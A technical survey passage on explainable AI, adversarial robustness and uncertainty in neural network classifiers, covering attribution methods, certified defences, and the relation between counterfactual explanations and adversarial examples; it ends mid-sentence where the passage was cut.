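# Explainable AI, adversarial robustness and uncertainty in deep learning

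## Explanations, adversarial examples and uncertainty estimates

Explainable AI, adversarial robustness and uncertainty quantification are areas of machine learning research relevant to how far people can rely on a neural network's output. A neural network is a function with many parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit the network to examples. Explainable AI produces explanations of why a network gave a particular output. Research on adversarial robustness studies whether small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can change that output. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely the output is to be wrong and whether more data would help.

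Much of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. Where only one class matters, $f(x)$ denotes its score.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number $\phi_i$ for its share in one prediction. The simplest choice is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ changes:

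$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel to explain image classifications. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and their absolute values, arranged as a picture, form a saliency map. They reasoned that the score is roughly linear near the input image $x$, and in a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative moves the score a lot.

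Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's own value, much as an analyst multiplies coefficients by values in a linear model:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model with no constant term these products add up to the score. For a deep network they generally do not.

Both methods read the slope at a single point, and they fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1. At $x=2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the slopes along a straight line to $x$ from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as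 a black image:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in $f$. The attributions always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Feature attributions can depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. Both results are valid because each explains a different comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that certain axioms single out integrated gradients as the only suitable method of its type. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution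 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four replacement sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies the method within a stated class.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network. It treats the score as the relevance of the output neuron, divides it among the neurons one layer down, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same at every layer. The paper defines the method as a set of constraints, so several algorithms qualify, and their results differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different attributions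 to two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey hold that the standard rules avoid this on particular families of architecture, but their claim does not cover other rules or architectures.

LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box and need only its outputs. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model $g$ to the network's behaviour near $x$:

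$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The software divides an image into patches, greys out random subsets of them and records the network's score for each altered image $z$. The vector $z'$ lists which patches remain, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The simple model $g$ is usually linear with a few non-zero weights, which form the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues require $g$ to match the network only near $x$. They concede that if the network is highly non-linear even there, there may be no sparse linear model that is faithful to it.

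SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are available. The formula averages how much the score changes when feature $i$ is added, over all orders in which the features can be added. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, so software samples the subsets. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and drops the complexity penalty.

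Sensible attribution methods can still disagree. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the entire change in $f$ to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different prediction. This is very close to the definition of an adversarial example.

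### Adversarial examples and defences

Given an input $x$ with correct label $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where the size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is at most a limit $\varepsilon$. The two most common norms in the literature are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single feature, and $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A classifier is adversarially robust at $x$ if no change within the limit alters its prediction, so a claim of robustness means little without a specified norm and limit.

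Attackers usually find such changes with derivatives. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $L$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The calculation is nearly the same as for a saliency map, with the loss in place of the class score.

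Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, seeks the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

An inner step searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training example, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples.

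Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns whichever class the original one picks most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change with $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

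can alter the new classifier's prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Ordinary adversarial training provides no certified radius. The evidence for it is that known attacks fail, and Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had only this kind of evidence. Their own certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty because the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. The smoothed classifier's prediction can also be wrong even when it is provably constant around an input.

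### The data manifold

Realistic inputs occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. For example, if a data set has two features that are always equal, every real case lies on the diagonal when the features are plotted against each other, and all other points are off-manifold. "Removing" the second feature of the point (1, 1) by setting it to zero gives (1, 0), which is well away from the diagonal and unlike anything in the training data. The network still returns a score for this point, but training did nothing to make that score sensible.

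LIME's greyed-out patches often produce such points. SHAP does too when the software uses a common shortcut, which is to treat features as independent and fill in the missing ones without regard to the rest. Lundberg and Lee start from a definition that avoids the problem, in which $v(S)$ is the average score over inputs that share the available values. Those inputs stay on the diagonal. This average is hard to estimate when there are many correlated features, and it can give credit to a feature the network ignores. Suppose the network computes $f(x)=x_1$, ignoring $x_2$, and both features average zero. At (1, 1) the independence shortcut gives the attribution (1, 0). The conditional version gives (½, ½), because on the diagonal $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$. The shortcut describes what the network computes, but it requires running the network on impossible inputs. The conditional version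 describes what can be inferred about the output from the features.

### Kinds and measures of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with car sales. A forecast may give a car an 80% chance of beating its quarterly target, with the remaining doubt due to a variable market. For a newly launched car, a forecast of 20% is itself uncertain because there is little sales history to base it on.

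A single network's score does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution, in practice by sampling. An ensemble gets a similar effect more crudely. Engineers train several networks for the same task, usually from different random starting points, and compare their outputs.

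Suppose two networks classify a photograph as cat or dog. If both give 50% to each class, the photograph is probably ambiguous. If one gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average is again 50%, but the uncertainty comes from the networks' disagreement. Entropy, which measures the spread of a probability distribution, can distinguish the two cases. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both. The average of the networks' own entropies is 1 bit in the first case and 0.08 bits in the second. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second. This difference measures disagreement, and researchers commonly use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate can be too low, since networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer. Uncertainty attribution divides an uncertainty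 estimate like this one among the input features, as ordinary attribution divides the class score.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. The user sets aside some labelled examples and scores how poorly the model predicts each one, for instance as one minus the probability it gives the true label. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. These sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average if new inputs come from the same source as the reserved examples. The guarantee does not hold for each input separately or for inputs that an attacker chooses.

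A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be calibrated without much skill. If half of all patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 50% chance of illness is calibrated, but it is useless for telling which patients are ill.

### Four separate properties

People often call a model reliable because it has one property when they need another. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, use notation that shows one such difference. An ordinary adversarial example replaces $x$ with a similar $x'$ that changes the prediction, whereas an attack on an explanation uses an $x'$ that changes the explanation but not the prediction.

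| Property | What varies | What must stay fixed | A case that has it and lacks another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust prediction | The input, within a stated limit | The predicted class | A model that calls every patient healthy with 99% confidence is robust; if a third are ill, it is not calibrated |
| Stable explanation | The input, slightly | The explanation | A map that highlights the centre of every image is stable and unfaithful |
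| Faithful explanation | Parts of the input, altered or removed | The match between the effect the explanation implies and the actual change in score | A linear model's weights describe it exactly, yet its prediction may be fragile |
| Calibrated confidence | The case, across many with equal confidence | The match between confidence and the share of correct predictions | A model calibrated on ordinary photographs may fail on adversarial ones |

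Sarpong and Commey list measures of an explanation's stability and faithfulness. One measure of stability is the largest change in the attribution within some radius of $x$. To measure faithfulness, one can subtract a random change $I$ from the input and compare the drop in score that the attribution implies, $I\cdot\phi$, with the actual drop, $f(x)-f(x-I)$. The average squared difference is called the attribution's infidelity. It depends on which changes the tester chooses, and off-manifold changes can distort it.

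The linear model in the table has the score $w\cdot x+b$, so its gradient is $w$ everywhere. The explanation therefore never changes, and its infidelity is zero. Suppose the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight has magnitude 0.01. An attacker can read the sign of each weight from the explanation and shift each number by one brightness level, 1/255, in the opposite direction. This lowers the score by about 5.9, which can easily be enough to flip the prediction.

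Conversely, an explanation can be unstable when the prediction is robust. Suppose the score is $10+|x_1|$ and any positive score counts as a "yes". The score is always positive, so no change to the input can alter the prediction. But the gradient jumps from −1 to +1 as $x_1$ passes through zero, and it is correct on both sides. An explanation that stayed the same across that point would be wrong on at least one side, so stability is not always desirable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input, makes the change gradual. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a noise-smoothed score, so the steadier explanation is faithful to a slightly different function.

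## Counterfactual and logical explanations as searches for adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example both come from a search for a nearby input that receives a different prediction. Let $h(x)$ be the class a model predicts for $x$, and let $D(x,x')$ be the distance between two inputs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both searches as the same problem:

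$$\min_{x'}\ D(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=y'\neq h(x)$$

Here $y'$ is the class the searcher wants, such as "loan granted" for a bank explaining a refusal, or whichever wrong label is useful to an attacker.

Software usually replaces the constraint with a penalty. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, used the formula on the left. Carlini and Wagner published the attack on the right the same year.

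$$\underbrace{\min_{x'}\ \big(f(x')-s\big)^2+\lambda\,D(x,x')}_{\text{explanation}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\min_{x'}\ c\,\ell(x')+D(x,x')}_{\text{attack}}$$

The target score $s$ is 0 if the bank lends to everyone with a positive score. The loss $\ell$ falls to zero once the model predicts the attacker's class. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the balance between changing the prediction and staying close to $x$.

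### How far apart the results are

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much the results of such searches can differ. If the score is assumed to be linear near the input, the counterfactual search moves the input in the same direction as Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, an attack that steps straight towards the boundary between classes. The three methods then differ only in how far they move the input.

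| Search | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | $\dfrac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$ |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | $c\,w$ |
| DeepFool | $-\dfrac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$ |

If $k$ stands for the number that multiplies $w$ in the attack, the distance between the two results has the upper bound

$$\lVert x_{\text{expl}}-x_{\text{attack}}\rVert_p\ \le\ \left\lVert\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\right)-kI\right\rVert_p\lVert w\rVert_p .$$

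For an exactly linear score, the distance between the two results is the difference between the two multipliers times $\lVert w\rVert_p$. Suppose a rejected applicant has a score of −1, the weights have length 2, the target is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. DeepFool moves the input by 0.5 and the counterfactual search moves it by 0.488. The two results converge as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different condition, $\lambda=\lVert w\rVert_2^2/(\lVert w\rVert_2^2-1)$, but this appears to be a mistake, because in the example it would stop the search three quarters of the way to the target.

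Other methods search the latent codes of a generative model, which turns each code into a realistic input, so the result stays near the data manifold. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared one such explanation method, C-CHVAE, with an attack called NAE. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and every feature is allowed to change. Their results can still differ because both sample randomly. If the searches stop at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from the original code, the results are at most $L(r_1+r_2)$ apart, where $L$ bounds how fast the generated input changes with the code.

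The bounds held on all three data sets tested, which covered income, bail and credit decisions. The researchers also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the average rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was 0.92 to 1.00 when both were gradient-based or both were generative, but 0.63 to 0.74 when their types differed. So the rankings depended more on whether the search kept to the data manifold than on whether its purpose was to explain or to attack.

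Two choices in the set-up favour similarity. Every feature could change, including age, which a bank would normally hold fixed when advising an applicant. Any switch from an unfavourable to a favourable prediction counted as a successful attack, even if the new prediction was correct.

### The dispute over equivalence

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks typically make small changes to very many features, while a good explanation changes few. They also thought that an adversarial image does not depict a possible world, because it lies outside the space of real images.

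Browne and Swift reject both points. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. Adversarial images also work after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that the procedures for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference lies in what the features mean. Income and age mean something to the person receiving the explanation, unlike the brightness of one pixel. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race explains a hiring decision well, even though it discredits the decision.

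Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a thought experiment to object that the two cannot be the same thing. An image classifier that was right about every image with a correct label would have no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify an image, but it would still have counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, the search might return a similar-looking 9.

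Freiesleben defines them as follows:

- A counterfactual to $x$ is an input $x'$ for which $D(x,x')$ is as small as possible subject to $h(x')\neq h(x)$.
- An adversarial example to $x$ is any input $x'$ with $D(x,x')<\varepsilon$ and $h(x')\neq h(x)$ whose predicted class differs from its true label.

The main difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example is that the adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas the counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A smaller difference is how close each must be to the original input. An attacker can use any misclassified input within the distance limit, and one further from the decision boundary may even work on more models. A counterfactual has to be the closest input that changes the prediction, because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. For example, if the counterfactual also changes an applicant's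 gender from female to male, she will conclude that gender mattered, even if the model ignores it.

Later papers often cite Freiesleben for the view that adversarial examples are a subset of counterfactuals. The definitions do not support this, since a misclassified input that is close to the original input but not the closest is adversarial without being a counterfactual.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce errors on images and sensible advice on loan forms. Images have many features, the data manifold is thin, and training images of different classes are far apart, so the nearest input with another label is likely to be one that the training data did not cover. Loan forms have fewer features with simpler relationships, and the search often includes constraints that keep its result realistic.

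### A loan applicant and a noisy photograph

Freiesleben describes a bank's model that rejects a person's loan application. One counterfactual is that the model would have accepted the application if the person had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. The applicant could also trick the model by claiming to have two more pets than they really do.

Both changes succeed, and both involve features that anyone understands, so the meaning of the features does not distinguish the two. "With two more pets you would have been accepted" is a clear explanation, even though a bank should not base its decision on pets.

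Freiesleben's criterion separates them if the bank ought to lend to the applicant with the higher salary and refuse the one with the pets. But someone has to supply those true labels for applicants who do not exist. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution uses a model to decide and not just to predict, the output determines the outcome, and there is no independent truth to compare it with. Repayment records help a little, but only for people who received loans. So misclassification is hardest to establish where counterfactual explanations are most popular. The bank also cannot tell from the form whether an applicant is honest, because one who really acquires two pets submits the same form as one who lies.

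A model may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after someone adds noise too faint to see. The accounts agree on this case. The noisy photograph is an adversarial example because the right label is still clearly "cat", and a list of tiny brightness changes to thousands of pixels means nothing to a reader. If no smaller change alters the prediction, the photograph is also a counterfactual under Freiesleben's definition. It is a faithful one, since the model does switch to "dog" at that point. The fault is in the model, so a better search for the nearest input would not remove it.

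Some image counterfactuals are easier to interpret. In Freiesleben's examples of handwritten digits, the search turns a 5 into a 6, or the reverse, by adding or removing a recognisable stroke at the lower left. This counts against placing the boundary between pixels and meaningful features, although Browne and Swift could reply that the stroke is meaningful even if no single pixel is.

Browne and Swift ask whether a person can understand the change, while Freiesleben asks whether the model is wrong about the result. These are best treated as separate tests, because the extra pets are easy to understand but probably lead to a wrong decision.

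### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual is a single input. Logical explanations instead describe what can happen across a whole region of inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define them within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input $x$. An abductive explanation is a set of features $A$ that, held at their current values, guarantee the prediction:

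$$\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\text{ and }x'_i=x_i\text{ for all }i\in A,\quad h(x')=h(x)$$

A contrastive explanation is a set of features $C$ that can change the prediction while all other features stay the same:

$$\text{for some }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\text{ and }x'_i=x_i\text{ for all }i\notin C,\quad h(x')\neq h(x)$$

In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that it no longer works if any feature is dropped. A set that works but may contain unnecessary features is called a weak explanation. Earlier definitions had no distance limit.

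The second formula is almost the definition of an adversarial example. Researchers in this field count any change of prediction within $\varepsilon$ as adversarial, whatever the true label, so in practice they agree with Browne and Swift. The features changed in any adversarial example form a weak contrastive explanation. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) states that a set of $k$ features can change the prediction only if some adversarial example alters at most $k$ features.

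Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features. The model predicts class 1 if $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which belongs to class 1.

With no distance limit, all three features must be fixed to guarantee the prediction. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes it, and so does setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 4, because 4 is less than 5.

If the total change, the $\ell_1$ distance, is limited to 1, setting $x_1$ to 0 is still possible. But if $x_1$ stays at 1, $x_2+x_3$ can rise only from 2 to 3, which is below 4, so feature 1 alone now guarantees the prediction.

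The abductive explanation changes again with the distance $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be stated, as it does for a claim of robustness. Up to a distance of 0.5, no change to the input alters the prediction, so the explanation is the empty set. Between 0.5 and 2, the explanation is feature 1. Beyond 2, it is all three features, because changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone can then raise the sum above 4.

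An abductive explanation lists the features that must stay fixed to prevent a nearby change of class. When a prediction is fully robust within $\varepsilon$, no features need to stay fixed, so the explanation is the empty set. This kind of explanation is narrower than what most people mean when they ask why the model chose a class.

### Duality

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped without missing one of the sets. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, at any given distance, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

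Fixing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation guarantees the prediction, because every set of features that could change it then includes at least one fixed feature. If all the features in one contrastive explanation are left free, changing them can change the prediction.

In the example without a distance limit, the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}. The only set that contains an element of each is {1, 2, 3}. Within distance 1, {1} is the only contrastive explanation and the only abductive one.

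An input can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. Suppose they are {1} and {2, 3}. Both are minimal, although one is smaller. The contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, because changing the prediction requires changing feature 1 together with one of the others. A person who sees only {2, 3} might wrongly conclude that feature 1 is irrelevant. Duality helps prevent this mistake by letting software use each kind of explanation to find more of the other, until it has listed them all.

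### Freeing one feature at a time

Huang and Marques-Silva compute an abductive explanation with a robustness tool, a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Hold every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, and run the tool to look for an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ that changes only free features.
3. If one exists, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
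4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

For the input (1, 1, 1) and distance 1, freeing feature 1 produces the adversarial example (0, 1, 1), so the algorithm fixes that feature again. Freeing feature 2 produces no adversarial example. Freeing features 2 and 3 together also produces none, because their sum still cannot exceed 3. The algorithm returns {1} after three runs of the tool.

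One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature allowed an adversarial example early on, it would still allow one later, when more features are free. The order in which features are tried can change which explanation is returned. If the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, an algorithm that tries feature 1 first will free it and return {2, 3}.

The tool must be able to hold chosen features fixed, report only real adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. Ordinary attacks such as projected gradient descent can miss adversarial examples that exist, so using such an attack could make the algorithm free a feature that matters. A timeout is less harmful because the algorithm then keeps the feature fixed. The final set still guarantees the prediction but may be larger than necessary.

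The algorithm runs the tool once per feature, which is slow for images. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses binary search to find contrastive explanations faster. It orders the features and finds the shortest initial stretch that allows an adversarial example when freed. The last feature in that stretch must belong to the explanation, and everything after it can be discarded. The search then repeats on the remaining features. For an explanation with 5 of 784 pixels, this takes roughly 50 runs of the tool instead of 784.

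In their 2023 paper, the same researchers argue that robustness tools are better used for explanation than for certification, which they consider futile. They are right that no fixed $\varepsilon$ can hold for every input, because a classifier on continuous inputs that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and a tiny step can change the class of inputs beside it. But a certificate whose radius varies by input, as in randomized smoothing, does not need a fixed $\varepsilon$.

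Robustness tools usually consider every input within the distance limit, including unrealistic (off-manifold) ones. A pixel may therefore stay in the explanation only because of an image that no camera would produce. Izza and Marques-Silva let the user add a constraint that excludes unwanted inputs. Excluding inputs can only make the prediction easier to guarantee, but the constraint is hard to write for photographs because nobody has a precise formula for a realistic one.

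### From 300 units to a small residual network

Before 2023, exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva raised this to 300, using the tool Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has six hidden layers but only five inputs, so an explanation takes five runs of Marabou. They allowed up to 80 minutes per run. Explanations took longer at $\varepsilon=0.1$ than at 0.05 because Marabou had to rule out more input points.

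Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, moved on to image classifiers by freeing many features at once. It is not safe to test features separately and then free all the harmless ones, because two features may be harmless alone and change the prediction together. FAME instead calculates a limit on their combined effect. For each competing class $i$, it finds a linear upper bound on how far that class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. The bound gives a starting value $b_i$, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead, and a worst-case contribution $c_{ij}$ from each feature $j$. FAME can free a whole set $F$ of features if

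$$b_i+\sum_{j\in F}c_{ij}\le 0\quad\text{for every competing class } i.$$

This works like packing a bag with several weight limits. Suppose the limits for two competing classes are 10 and 20, and three features have weights (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME starts with the third feature because its largest share of either limit, 30%, is the smallest of the three. It then adds the first, for a total of (5, 11). Adding the second would bring the first class's total to 12, above its limit of 10, so that feature stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the bounds, which are tighter because fewer features are allowed to vary, and tries again.

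The bounds are conservative, so the features that stay fixed always guarantee the prediction, but some may be unnecessary. On smaller networks, a final pass with an exact tool can remove these. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the earlier method VERIX+ kept an average of 160 of 784 pixels and took 57 seconds. Combined with FAME, it kept 114 and took 34 seconds. For a fully connected network that classifies traffic signs, the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds, but the explanations grew from 313 to 333 features.

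The largest network was ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs and has two residual blocks, five convolutional layers and two linear layers. Its developers had trained it against changes of 2/255 per pixel value, the same limit used for the explanations. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure, which includes final checks, freed a reported average of 241. On average, more than half the pixels remained in the explanation, which was not proven to be minimal.

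This is a large advance on 20 units, but ResNet-2B is still tiny by current standards. Even a correct explanation is hard to read when it lists hundreds of pixels. Like a robustness certificate, the guarantee does not show that the prediction is right.

### Counterfactual training

If counterfactuals look like noise because the model is fragile, one remedy is to train the model differently. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) runs the counterfactual search during training and uses its results twice.

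The search starts from a training example $x$ with label $y$, picks another class at random and changes the input step by step until the model predicts that class. From the early part of the search, the method takes the most altered version in which no feature has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. It trains the model to give this version, $x'_{\text{early}}$, the original label. The end of the search supplies a finished counterfactual, $x'_{\text{end}}$, which the method compares with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. Leaving out a term that keeps the scores from growing too large, training minimises

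$$L(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L(x'_{\text{early}},y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[f_+(x'_{\text{end}})-f_+(x^+)\big],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $f_+$ is the score for the target class. The last term lowers the score of counterfactuals and raises that of real examples, so an unrealistic input becomes less able to pass for the target class.

The method separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from Freiesleben's criterion. The model may still classify $x'_{\text{early}}$ correctly, and then $x'_{\text{early}}$ is just a training example moved in a risky direction, not an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense.

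They tested small networks on four artificial data sets, four tabular ones and handwritten digits. On the tabular data and the digits, they attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each feature by up to 0.1. When the changes were larger, the accuracy of conventionally trained networks fell almost to zero in some cases, while networks with counterfactual training stayed much more accurate. Counterfactual training left accuracy on unaltered data about the same, except on one credit data set, where it fell substantially.

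Versions of the method with one part removed are a harder baseline than a conventional network, which is easy to beat. The version without the $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ term is a form of adversarial training, and the full method was more robust. However, the method was not compared with the strongest existing defences and has no certificate of robustness, so a stronger attack might be more effective.

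The counterfactuals also became more realistic. Their average distance from real examples of the target class fell by about 16% across the nine data sets, although two showed no significant change. When certain features, such as age, had to stay fixed, the total change needed to reach the other class fell by 18% on average, but it rose by 18% on one credit data set and by 35% on the digits. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the rise on the digits to the fragility of the conventional network, which a small adversarial change could push into another class. On the income data, the search reached the target class within the same number of steps in 68% of cases, down from 99%. An applicant who wants to change as little as possible to get a different decision may therefore be worse off with the more robust model, even if its advice is more realistic.

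## Why networks trained against attacks have clearer gradients

The saliency map of an ordinary image classifier often looks like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes it much clearer. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on handwritten digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and larger photographs from ImageNet. In adversarially trained networks, the large gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, whereas in ordinary networks they formed no recognisable pattern.

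The researchers also let an attack change each image far more than training had allowed. Adversarial examples for an ordinary network still looked like the original images with noise added, while those for a robust network often looked like members of another class. Researchers now call gradients with these properties perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) that randomized smoothing also produces them, so they are not unique to adversarial training.

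Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that learns to ignore them relies on features more like the ones people use. In their artificial example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all by shifting each one slightly. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. Ordinary training spreads these weights thinly over the weak features, while adversarial training concentrates them on the strong one. The adversarially trained classifier therefore has a clearer gradient, but it is less accurate when there is no attack. In this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

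### Distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a geometric explanation. They define the robustness $\rho(x)$ of a prediction as the $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different predicted class. They define alignment as

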